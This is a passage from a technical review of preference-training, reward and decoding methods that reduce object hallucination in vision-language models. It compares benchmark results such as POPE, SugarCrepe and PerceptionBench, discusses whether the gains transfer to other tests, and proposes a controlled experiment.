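Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *mDPO* by training Bunny, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, a test of invented content, the version trained without images did as well as the other or slightly better. So the images added nothing measurable to what the model learned from those pairs.

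### Keeping the answer and changing the image

Wang and colleagues added a loss in which the answer stays the same and the image changes from m to m′:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(g(m,y) - g(m',y)\big)$$

If a model ignores the image, the two values of g are equal and the loss stays at 0.69. The image m′ is a random crop of the original. The training objective also includes an anchor, a term that keeps g(m,y) above zero, because DPO can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely.

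On Object HalBench, DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mention an absent object from 54.7 to 49.0 per cent, and mDPO reduced it to 35.7. For Bunny, the figures were 43.0 per cent before training, 44.3 with DPO and 27.0 with mDPO. However, some of Bunny's improvement came from less complete descriptions. In another test, they covered 67.4 per cent of the objects present, compared with 75.6 before training.

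A random crop is also easy to recognize as a crop. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, argue that a model can learn to reject such images without checking any detail against the answer. Their method, S-VCO, uses two images that each have a correct answer of their own. It also compares each image with no image at all, written ∅:

$$L_{\text{attend}} = -\log \sigma\big(g(m,y) - g(\varnothing,y)\big), \qquad L_{\text{reject}} = -\log \sigma\big(g(\varnothing,y) - g(m',y)\big)$$

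The right image has to make the answer more likely than it is with no image, and the wrong image has to make it less likely. S-VCO then swaps the roles, so that m′ becomes the right image for its own answer y′. A model that rejected every edited picture would therefore fail half the comparisons. A model could still learn to match pictures that look edited with answers that describe unusual things, a shortcut also available to models trained on CounterCurate's above-below pairs.

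The 11,000 image pairs come partly from CounterCurate. Wu and colleagues kept pairs that a CLIP-type encoder represents as similar but DINOv2 represents as different, much like the CLIP-blind pairs used in MMVP. After training on these pairs, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave improved by over 20 per cent on tests for invented content, about 10 per cent on general tests and 4 per cent on tests centred on vision. In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues used a different dataset for the models trained with DPO and mDPO, so it's unclear how much of their method's advantage comes from its loss function.

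### The term that does not cancel

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object to the algebra of these methods. In DPO, the term with Z cancels because both answers belong to the same image and question. When the image changes, the difference in rewards is

$$r(m,q,y) - r(m',q,y) = g(m,y) - g(m',y) + \beta \log \frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)}$$

The last term remains, and mDPO leaves it out. The same is true of S-VCO, which compares an image with no image.

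For a sense of its size, take β = 1 and a question with two possible answers, where the right one has a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Suppose the frozen model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.3 on the altered one. Then

$$Z(m,q) = 0.9e + 0.1 = 2.55, \qquad Z(m',q) = 0.3e + 0.7 = 1.52$$

and the missing term is log(2.55 / 1.52) = 0.52. At the start of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap in g has size 1 − σ(0) = 0.5 without the term and 1 − σ(0.52) = 0.37 with it. If the term is a fixed number for each pair, leaving it out changes how strongly a pair affects the model but not the direction. The objection is correct, though it doesn't make the earlier losses useless.

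Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, had already raised it. Their method, SymMPO, compares two answers on each image, preferring y to y′ on m and y′ to y on m′. Z cancels in both comparisons. The pair also closes the shortcut in ordinary DPO. A model that ignores the image has the same gap d between the answers both times, so its total loss is

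$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d) \ge 2\log 2 = 1.39$$

and it can't do better than having no preference.

Deng and colleagues' own method, In-Context Visual Contrastive Optimization (IC-VCO), puts both images into one prompt and adds an instruction to answer about the first or the second. Training teaches the model to prefer the answer that fits the chosen image. Both answers share the same prompt, so Z cancels here too. People usually supply one image at a time, so the training also includes single-image comparisons. An extra loss pulls the single-image preferences towards the two-image preferences when the two-image preferences are correct and more confident.

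To estimate how much the missing term lowers scores, Deng and colleagues compared a loss that swaps images with one that swaps answers. Models trained with the image-swapping loss scored 1.97 points lower with one set of training images and 0.56 points lower with another. The two losses also train the model to distinguish different things, so the missing term may explain only part of the gap.

### Crude negatives and careful edits

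Deng and colleagues' second complaint is that the wrong images, whether retrieved or newly generated, differ from the original in style, background and lighting, so a model can reject them on those grounds without learning any detail. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* that adding noise to images or cropping them teaches a model to spot image damage.

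Deng and colleagues had one model plan a small edit, an image editor carry it out, and the first model check the result. This produced 19,453 pairs with an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 out of 100, compared with 72.88 for pairs with a newly generated picture. During training, models chose correctly less often on the edited pairs, as expected if the easy clues were gone.

The table gives average scores over five benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter models. In each cell, the first figure is for training with generated images and the second for training with edited ones.

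| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.3, 60.4 | 65.0, 66.1 |
| mDPO | 61.6, 62.0 | 65.7, 66.2 |
| S-VCO | 60.8, 61.4 | 66.0, 66.3 |
| SymMPO | 61.5, 62.1 | 65.9, 66.1 |
| IC-VCO | 62.8, 63.4 | 66.3, 66.8 |

Edited images helped every method, but usually by less than a point. IC-VCO came first each time. With edited images, it beat ordinary DPO by 3 points on one model and 0.7 on the other. S-VCO did not consistently beat mDPO when both used the same data.

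IC-VCO's ablations suggest that the anchor matters a great deal, although it does not compare images. Removing it lowered the score with LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave from 63.35 to 61.15. The score fell to 62.69 without the single-image comparisons and to 63.04 without the loss that links the two kinds of comparison. Some of mDPO and IC-VCO's lead over DPO may therefore come from keeping good answers likely.

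On BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, IC-VCO with edited images raised both models' scores by about 4 points, far more than the other methods did for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave. Many BLINK questions include more than one image, so training on prompts with two images may have helped. But on AMBER, a test for invented content, both models scored lower on questions about relations between objects after IC-VCO training than before it, with LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave falling from 74.5 to 70.5. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because only 828 of the edits changed a relation.

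### Removing the object but keeping the scene

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, choose images that a particular model is likely to get wrong. A bathroom suggests a sink, for example, so a model may mention one even after somebody has hidden it. Their procedure has three steps:

1. An object detector finds an object, and software masks it repeatedly until the detector no longer finds it.
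2. The model describes the masked image ten times. Yang and colleagues keep the image if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.
3. From the model's own descriptions, they take two continuations of the same text, one accurate and one containing an absent object. DPO trains the model to prefer the accurate one.

Both sentences are paired with the same masked image, so this is ordinary DPO and Z cancels. The training images came from 8,000 photographs. For testing, Yang and colleagues made about 800 masked images from other photographs, keeping only those on which several models all hallucinated the missing object.

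The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also compares single sentences. For the last row, Yang and colleagues added masked images to SENTINEL's data as wrong images for a correct description, as mDPO does with cropped images.

| Training | Ordinary photographs: descriptions with an absent object | Masked images: descriptions with the missing object | Masked images: wrong "yes" when asked about it |
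|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| mDPO | 30.7% | 53.2% | 50.7% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 38.8% | 38.3% |
| HII-DPO, random objects masked | 9.3% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| SENTINEL with masked images added | 1.5% | 8.6% | 13.5% |

On ordinary photographs, HII-DPO was only slightly better than SENTINEL, so most of that improvement doesn't depend on removing objects. Comparing single sentences mattered more, since the rate rose from 4.0 to 12.5 per cent when Yang and colleagues compared whole descriptions instead. Choosing objects that the model tends to invent made the most difference on the masked test images, which resemble the training images.

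HII-DPO had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5 to 77.8 per cent, while the score on MM-Vet, which uses open-ended questions, rose from 31.0 to 33.8. The combination in the last row did more harm, lowering SENTINEL's scores on all four general tests, including VQAv2 from 78.4 to 77.0. Yang and colleagues explain that a description of the original photograph is still mostly true of the masked one. If only the sink is masked, training that makes the whole description less likely also penalizes the correct mention of the stove, and the model's answers become shorter and more cautious.

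Results for newer models point to a language prior. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered that the missing object was present in 3.6 per cent of cases, but it mentioned the object in 47.0 per cent of its descriptions. The model could evidently detect that the object was missing when the question drew attention to it. HII-DPO reduced the error rate in descriptions to 17.4 per cent. The original rate was high partly because Yang and colleagues selected images on which models had made this mistake.

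### Penalizing confidence without the image

VIGIL, from Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, needs no second picture. It runs the model normally and then again with the text unable to attend to any visual token, which they call the blind state. To ordinary DPO it adds the loss

$$L_{\text{blind}} = -\log \sigma\big(g(m,y) - g(\text{blind},y)\big)$$

This penalizes a model that is as confident in the right answer without the image as with it. The two terms have different inputs, so Deng and colleagues' objection about Z applies here too. VIGIL also trains on wrong answers that contain plausible details absent from the image.

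A weight α reduces the penalty for answers that already depend on the image:

$$\alpha = 1 - \tanh\big|\log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \text{blind},q)\big|$$

If the image makes an answer 20 times as likely, the difference in logarithms is 3 and α is only 0.005. A long description could exceed that ratio by getting the general scene right, even if every small detail were wrong. The penalty therefore trains a model to use the image, but gives it little incentive to use any particular detail.

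Xiao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On the hardest questions in POPE, a test of object presence, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.8 with DPO and 86.9 with VIGIL. With the 72-billion-parameter version, VIGIL led DPO by 5.3 points. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the smaller model scored 48.0 with DPO and 49.5 with VIGIL. On RefCOCOg, which tests locating objects from a description, it scored 44.8 per cent with DPO and 49.5 per cent with VIGIL, although VIGIL does not train on boxes.

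The ablations used POPE's easier, randomly chosen questions, where VIGIL scored 88.5 and DPO 86.2. Without the blind comparison, VIGIL fell to 85.3, below plain DPO, even though it kept the harder wrong answers, so the effects of the parts aren't simply additive. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of 5.7 points for VIGIL on these questions, but the baseline of 82.8 is DPO's score on the hardest ones. Compared with DPO's score on the same questions, the gain is 2.3 points.

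### Rewards that depend on the evidence

GRPO and DAPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, usually reward an answer only for being correct. Like visual instruction tuning, they therefore give a lucky guess as much credit as a careful reading of the image. Three methods add a test of whether the image affected the answer.

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) introduced PAPO, which encourages the model to change its predictions when random parts of the image are hidden. The paper reports average gains of 4.4 to 17.5 per cent over GRPO and DAPO on eight reasoning benchmarks, and 8.0 to 19.1 per cent on tasks where the question itself provides little information. A manual check found 30.5 per cent fewer perception errors.

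*DeFacto* (2025) hides the decisive evidence instead. The model marks the regions it relies on, reasons about them and answers. When training masks those regions, the correct answer is "unknown". This requirement is stricter than PAPO's because the model has to recognize that it can no longer answer. A model could satisfy it by answering "unknown" whenever it detects a mask, unless the training also includes images with an irrelevant region masked.

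In *CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the intervention happens inside the language model. It finds the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention from the question, more than two standard deviations above the average. It then replaces the information they pass on with the average over all visual tokens. Let ρ be the probability of the model's response in the normal run divided by its probability after this change. Training adds a bonus proportional to

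$$\rho - \log \rho - 1$$

The bonus is 0 when ρ is 1, meaning the evidence made no difference. It is 0.31 when the evidence doubles the response's probability and 0.19 when the evidence halves it. Because the formula rewards any influence of the image, the ordinary reward for right answers has to steer that influence toward correct responses. CFPO also removes whatever the model attends to, which may be the wrong part of the picture.

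Yu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 38,870 reasoning questions and tested all the versions below. POPE and TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) come closest to measuring perception alone.

| Training | POPE | TextVQA | Mathematics and logic, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.1% | 73.9% | 47.7% |
| GRPO with PAPO | 86.5% | 74.6% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with CFPO | 87.9% | 75.1% | 49.6% |
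| DAPO | 88.4% | 76.1% | 49.5% |
| DAPO with PAPO | 86.4% | 76.4% | 52.8% |
| DAPO with CFPO | 88.5% | 77.3% | 53.7% |

CFPO improved perception scores by 0.1 to 1.2 points and mathematics and logic scores by 1.9 to 4.3. PAPO lowered the POPE score both times. PAPO's drop in perception errors may still be real, since reading a diagram correctly while solving a problem differs from saying whether a photograph contains a car. But these figures are weak evidence that either method makes a model see much better.

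Results for other models look similar. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, CFPO scored 0.7 points above PAPO on POPE and 0.3 below it on TextVQA, but 3.2 points above it on the geometry test Geo3k. With a small Qwen3-VL reasoning model, CFPO averaged 9.1 points above GRPO across nine benchmarks, but scored only 2.4 points above it on counting.

The ablations support CFPO's choice of what to remove. Replacing the information with an average over text tokens, which disrupts the model more generally, gave no improvement over GRPO. Adding noise scored 55.0 per cent across all ten tests, close to the 55.3 per cent achieved with the image average. CFPO made each training step about 50 per cent slower.

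Some of the published examples show a model relying less on its language prior. One question is how many colours a rainbow flag would have without yellow. The models trained with GRPO and PAPO listed the seven colours of a rainbow and answered six, while the one trained with CFPO listed the flag's six colours and answered five. In another example, about a half-eaten pizza, the CFPO model answered correctly but its reasoning made no sense.

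### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding uses a similar comparison but involves no training. It changes only how the model picks each word, and the weights stay the same. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) runs the model on the original image m and a distorted copy m′, then combines the two scores s for each possible next word w:

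$$s_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+a)\,s(w \mid m) - a\,s(w \mid m')$$

Suppose that a is 1, and that "sink" scores 2.0 with the real image and 1.9 with the distorted one, while "stove" scores 1.8 and 0.8. "Sink" is more likely under ordinary decoding. The new scores are 2.1 for "sink" and 2.8 for "stove", because distorting the image lowered the score for "stove" more.

On one set of POPE's hardest questions, contrastive decoding raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 70.6 to 75.1 per cent and LLaVA-1.5's from 75.1 to 76.1. In results Wang and colleagues collected for LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object only from 53.6 to 48.8 per cent. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the method does not reduce such errors. Contrastive decoding also runs the model twice for every word, whereas a model trained with VIGIL or CFPO runs only once.

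## Whether such training improves sight or only scores on similar tests

Counterfactual training raises scores most on tests that resemble the training data. NegCLIP, for example, did far better than the original CLIP on ARO's relation test but slightly worse on Winoground, whose captions people wrote. Its gain on ARO could mean that it has learned to tell which animal is eating and which is drinking, or that it has mainly learned how programs make wrong captions.

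### Wrong captions that give themselves away

One of ARO's wrong captions, "the grass is eating the horse", can be rejected without seeing the photograph. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how often models could pick the right caption from the text alone. It used Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker, and counted the caption each model rated higher as its answer. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and similar tests, one or the other of these text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP.

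Simple rules, such as swapping two nouns, produced the wrong captions in these tests, and similar rules produced NegCLIP's training captions. A model could therefore gain points by giving a low score to any caption that reads oddly.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove these clues, starting from captions in the COCO collection:

1. ChatGPT rewrites a caption by replacing, swapping or adding something, with instructions to keep it sensible and grammatical.
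2. People discard rewrites that still fit the photograph, as can happen when "girl" replaces "child".
3. For each question, Vera and the grammar checker rate both captions. The two differences in rating, right caption minus wrong, place the question in a cell of a grid. The opposite cell holds questions where the wrong caption has the same advantage. Random deletion then leaves equal numbers in both cells.

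For example, if 80 questions favour the right caption by a certain amount and 20 favour the wrong one by the same amount, 20 of each are kept. The final test has 7,512 questions, and the two text-only models score between 49 and 50 per cent on it, which is chance level.

Hsieh and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without hard negatives. They also rebuilt the older tests from COCO captions, so the main difference from SugarCrepe is how the wrong captions were made. In the second row, the hard negatives are the same type as the test's wrong captions.

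| Training | Replaced words, older style | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, older style | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| With hard negatives | 94.5% | 88.3% | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 95.3% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.5% |

The gain from hard negatives shrinks from 17.5 to 3.5 points for replaced words and from 25.7 to 5.4 points for swapped words, so about a fifth remains in each case. The remaining gain may reflect real learning, because it carries over to other types of change. Training on replaced words alone raised SugarCrepe accuracy by 4.1 points on swapped words and by 4.6 points on added words.

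SugarCrepe also has weaknesses. Its third step removes only the clues that Vera and the grammar checker can detect. It also uses COCO photographs, as does much of the training it is meant to judge. In *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Language Compositionality*, Oh, Cho and colleagues (2024) avoided this overlap by training on two other collections. The original CLIP scored 73.1 per cent on SugarCrepe. Their version of NegCLIP scored 84.5 when trained on COCO, and 83.4 and 80.9 when trained on the other collections, so the overlap probably explains no more than a third of the gain.

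### When every small change means "wrong"

Every altered caption in NegCLIP's training is wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues suspected that models trained this way learn to detect alterations, whether or not the meaning has changed (*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, 2024). They tested this with hard positives, which are captions that have been altered slightly but are still true. For a photograph of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive.

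The test has 27,443 captions with a word or phrase replaced and 28,748 with phrases reordered, such as "the open door and the crouched cat" for "the crouched cat and the open door". The original and altered captions are both true, and a model gets credit only if it scores both above a false one. The table gives results for replaced words. DAC-LLM is a method that trains CLIP on hard negatives together with several captions per image written by a language model.

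| Model | Original caption beats the false one | Both true captions beat the false one |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% |
| CLIP trained on hard negatives | 73.9% | 55.7% |
| CLIP trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| People | 97% | 97% |

DAC-LLM's drop of 38.7 points is the most striking figure, but some drop is inevitable because the second column is a harder test, on which even random guessing scores 16.7 points lower. Each model's lead over CLIP is a fairer measure. DAC-LLM's lead falls from 26 points to 2, so almost all of its apparent progress on this test was sensitivity to changed words. NegCLIP's lead falls only from 7.0 points to 5.3.

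Kamath and colleagues also counted how often a model ranked the false caption between the two true ones. They conclude that training on hard negatives nearly always makes this error more common, but in their results it became more common in only 11 of 16 comparisons with CLIP. For replaced words, NegCLIP made the error slightly less often than CLIP did. The criticism is well supported for DAC-LLM and closely related methods, but less so for NegCLIP.

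The remedy is to train on hard positives too. Kamath and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 to write one for each of 591,753 COCO captions. Adding these to the hard negatives gave the best result in the second column among the models above. Training on hard positives alone gave only 49.8 per cent, presumably because the model learned that changes never matter. Training on reordered phrases also helped little with replaced words, and vice versa.

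Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, built a similar test by adding a second true caption to 4,757 SugarCrepe questions. If the original caption is "a tractor and two boats beside the water" and the false one puts them "far from the water", the second true caption might be "couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The false caption shares more words with the original than the second true caption does. A language model wrote the new captions, and two experts corrected them.

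Which training method looks better can depend on the test. When Li and Li trained CLIP on generated hard negatives, it scored 86.4 per cent on SugarCrepe but only 58.0 on SugarCrepe++, below the original CLIP's 59.8. Adding generated hard positives lowered the SugarCrepe score to 85.4 but raised the SugarCrepe++ score to 66.4.

A model that fails to treat "chestnut" as a kind of brown has a problem with language more than with sight. Dumpala and colleagues locate the main bottleneck in the text encoders of the models they tested. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so these results don't directly apply to it. *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) adapts the test to models that write answers, including GPT-4o, by placing all three captions in the prompt. The image equivalent of a hard positive would be an edit that leaves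 the answer unchanged, such as recolouring the sofa when the question is which way the dog faces.

### What CLIP loses in the process

A model that gets better at rejecting wrong captions may get worse at other tasks. Oh and colleagues checked for this using 11 tests of how well models combine objects, attributes and relations, 21 classification tasks and three retrieval collections. None of the training in their table used COCO, which overlaps with the retrieval tests.

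| Model | Combining objects, attributes and relations | Classification | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.1% | 57.1% | 60.0% | 45.8% |
| DAC-LLM | 54.7% | 51.1% | 36.9% | 52.4% |
| NegCLIP, retrained | 53.5% | 54.1% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| FSC-CLIP | 53.5% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

DAC-LLM lost 6 points in classification and 23 in finding captions. Finding images improved for every model, so the damage is not general.

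Oh and colleagues blame the use of a single vector per caption. CLIP gives a caption and its altered version nearly the same vector, so pushing them apart also disturbs the other information in those vectors. Their method, FSC-CLIP, also compares the image with individual words. For each word, it averages the image's patch vectors, giving more weight to patches that resemble the word, and compares the result with the word's vector. It then adds up these similarities to score the caption.

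FSC-CLIP also softens the loss. If p<sub>0</sub> is the probability of the right caption and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>3</sub> are those of three altered ones, the loss for one image is

$$L = -\sum_{k=0}^{3} y_k\,(1-p_k)^2 \log p_k, \qquad y_0 = 0.985, \quad y_1 = y_2 = y_3 = 0.005$$

The factor (1 − p)² reduces the effect of examples the model already gets right. For the right caption, it falls from 0.36 when p<sub>0</sub> is 0.4 to 0.01 when p<sub>0</sub> is 0.9. The small values of y for altered captions allow for the chance that some of them are true.

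FSC-CLIP reduces, but does not eliminate, the trade-off between finding captions and doing well on the 11 tests. With only the word-level loss, the model scored 61.6 per cent at finding captions and 51.7 on the tests. With only the ordinary hard-negative loss, it scored 47.4 and 54.0. The full method scored between these two versions on both measures.

Multimodal models seem to lose less from this training. CounterCurate mixed its pairs with LLaVA's original training data and improved the model's answers to open-ended questions. Preference training on images with objects removed lowered LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score by less than a point.

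### Gains on independent tests

A test is independent if its questions were not produced by the training method or a similar procedure. Three of the 11 tests used by Oh and colleagues are close to independent: Winoground, which has hand-written captions; WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations; and SPEC, which tests size, position and number. Oh and colleagues tested 17 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, most of them trained on hard negatives. All but one gained at least 18 points on ARO, but 15 of the 17 scored lower than the original CLIP on Winoground. The highest score on WhatsUp was 43.2 per cent, compared with 41.5 for the original CLIP, and the highest on SPEC was 34.6, compared with 31.9.

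These figures are the sceptics' best evidence. If training on hard negatives had taught CLIP to perceive arrangement in general, its WhatsUp scores should have risen more. However, all 17 versions are small CLIP models that compare summary vectors, which hold little information about position.

The next table separately covers methods that use altered images or train a multimodal model. For each method, it shows the gain on a test close to the training and the gain on a more distant one. Gains are relative to the model before training, except for CF-VLM, where they are relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

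| Method and model | Test close to the training | More distant test |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, CLIP | ARO relations: +25.8 | Winoground, choosing captions: +1.5 |
| CounterCurate, LLaVA-1.5 | Left, right, above and below: +36.8 | MM-Vet: +4.1; POPE: −0.3 |
| CF-VLM, Qwen-VL | ARO: +6.4 | POPE: +0.5 to +1.2 |
| DiG, Qwen3-VL (8B) | Drawing boxes in RefCOCO: +4.7 | MMVP: +1.4; V*: +2.1 |

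The gains shrink sharply as tests differ more from the training tasks, but most don't vanish. Jusheng Zhang and colleagues report that CF-VLM beat ordinary fine-tuning on the MME benchmark by 2.0 points on colour and 1.4 on position. Preference training with two images in one prompt produced the largest gain on a broad test of perception, about 4 points on BLINK, though the two-image format may have helped.

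DiG has results on both MMVP and V*, but these benchmarks are too small to show gains of this size. V* has 191 questions, so two models that each score about 80 per cent would have to differ by around 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if researchers compared them question by question. The main results for CF-VLM do not include MMVP, V* or NaturalBench. NaturalBench would suit the method well because it pairs each question with two photographs that need different answers.

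NegCLIP, CounterCurate, CF-VLM and DiG all came out before PerceptionBench, HumanSightBench and Humanity's First Exam, so their original papers could not include these tests.

### Learning to look on computer screens

Another kind of training has been tested on PerceptionBench. Yao and colleagues trained two Qwen models to locate items on computer screens. A language model writes the code for an invented interface, and software renders it, so the exact position of every button is known. The Qwen model must then mark the point that matches an instruction. It can crop the image up to three times, and the software enlarges each crop.

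The models were first trained to imitate successful attempts by a larger Qwen model, then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the model marked the right point and, if it did, whether its crops covered the target. A second language model also rated the written reasoning. Both stages changed only the weights of the models' language component, and neither included ordinary questions about photographs.

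Scores on PerceptionBench rose even though it contains no screen-location tasks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 38.6 to 42.1 per cent after imitation learning and to 45.1 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 46.6 to 52.6 and then 59.7 per cent after the same two stages, and its counting accuracy rose from 48.5 to 61.8 per cent.

More than half of the 13-point gain depended on magnification rather than better sight. Qwen3.8-27B scored 46.6 per cent when it answered directly, without crops, and 52.2 per cent when Yao and colleagues supplied the crops without enlarging them. The gain from imitation to reinforcement learning is a cleaner measure because both versions could zoom. It was 3.0 points for one model and 7.1 for the other.

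Transfer also depended on what the training rewarded. When rewarded only for giving the right point in the right format, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved slightly on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on screens, but fell from 42.1 to 40.9 per cent on PerceptionBench. Training with the full reward raised both scores. A model trained on counterfactual pairs could likewise improve at the training task in a way that does not help on other tasks.

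Other training without counterfactual pairs has also raised scores on tests of fine detail. Training on answers from zoomed-in images added 4.7 points to Qwen3-VL's score on V*, and training to find where a crop came from added 7.8 points to Qwen2.5-VL's. Both gains are larger than DiG's, though the starting models and set-ups differ.

The evidence on denser captions is more limited. Li and Li list two versions of CLIP trained on detailed descriptions. The one trained on simulated scenes scored 69.2 per cent on ARO and the one trained on 20,000 videos scored 67.0, compared with 61.1 for the original CLIP and 76.0 for NegCLIP. Familiarity with rule-made captions raises scores on ARO, so this comparison favours NegCLIP. On SugarCrepe, the version trained on videos gained only 1.2 points. VITRIX-CLIPIN improved LLaVA-1.5's score on MMVP, but it combined long captions with edited images, so its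 overall result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

Training on counterfactual pairs usually means training on more data. Li and Li's comparison lists 500,000 generated captions for NegCLIP and 2 million for CE-CLIP, so a difference between the two models' scores could come from either the method or the amount of data. Jusheng Zhang and colleagues generated one counterfactual sample for every original, which doubled the data.

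In *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, Go, Lee and Choi (2026) use counterfactual captions to choose training data rather than add to it, keeping the amount of data, the loss and the model's design fixed. They replace a noun in a caption with an invented word and measure how far the caption's similarity to the image falls. If replacing "bicycle" leaves the similarity unchanged, that word was contributing little. They then keep the half of the collection whose captions are most sensitive to such changes.

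CLIP models trained on this half scored 1.9 points higher on VL-CheckList's relation questions than models trained on the full dataset, and 1.0 point higher than models trained on an equally large half chosen by overall match. Training NegCLIP on the same half raised its score by 3.8 points. These are small models trained from scratch, and the full-data version classified only about 7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. VL-CheckList is also one of the tests in which Hsieh and colleagues found that wrong captions can be identified without the image, although the SugarCrepe score improved too.

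*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the volume of training data alone does not explain the gains. The method collects a CLIP model's retrieval errors, such as a picture of a girl in a red shirt on the wrong type of swing, and edits only the detail that makes the match wrong. With 107,000 generated samples, 26 to 75 per cent fewer than comparable methods used, RePair was the best at ranking the right match first. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training ones, so this result shows that the model learned efficiently, but not that its learning transfers to other collections.

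None of these studies trains one multimodal model on counterfactual pairs and another on the same number of ordinary examples, with the same amount of computation, and then compares the two on tests unrelated to either training set.

The makers of the largest models disclose too little about their training data to determine whether counterfactual pairs contributed to the rise in MMVP scores since 2024. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training data, and the total that the Qwen Team gives for Qwen3-VL doesn't show how many of the images came in near-identical pairs.

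### A fair trial

Researchers could settle the question with one open multimodal model and four training sets. Each set would have the same number of images and answer tokens, and each version of the model would train for the same number of steps:

- Edited pairs, with the same question for both pictures. In most pairs the answer changes. In the rest, the edit leaves it unchanged, so that the model cannot learn that every edit matters.
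- Edited pictures with the same kinds of questions, but only one picture from each pair. This set keeps the traces of editing and the style of question, and removes the contrast.
- Unedited photographs with the same kinds of questions.
- Unedited photographs with long, detailed descriptions.

The most important test would use pairs of unedited photographs. Somebody would photograph a scene, turn a mug around or take one apple from a bowl, and photograph it again. People who have not seen the training questions would write the test questions, with several wordings for each. The researchers should also run PerceptionBench and HumanSightBench without a zoom tool, so the results reflect the model's first look.

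If the model trained on pairs beats the other three on new edited pictures but not on the photographed pairs, it has learned only to handle edited pictures. If the model trained on single edited pictures does just as well everywhere, the contrast within pairs adds nothing. Counterfactual pairs improve sight if the model trained on them leads on both the photographed pairs and the general tests.

The lead would have to be large enough to measure. PerceptionBench has 3,000 questions, so for two models that each answer about half of them correctly, the 95 per cent margin on the difference is roughly

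$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{3000}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. Many of the gains on independent tests have been smaller than that, so the researchers would need several training runs of each version and a few thousand photographed pairs.
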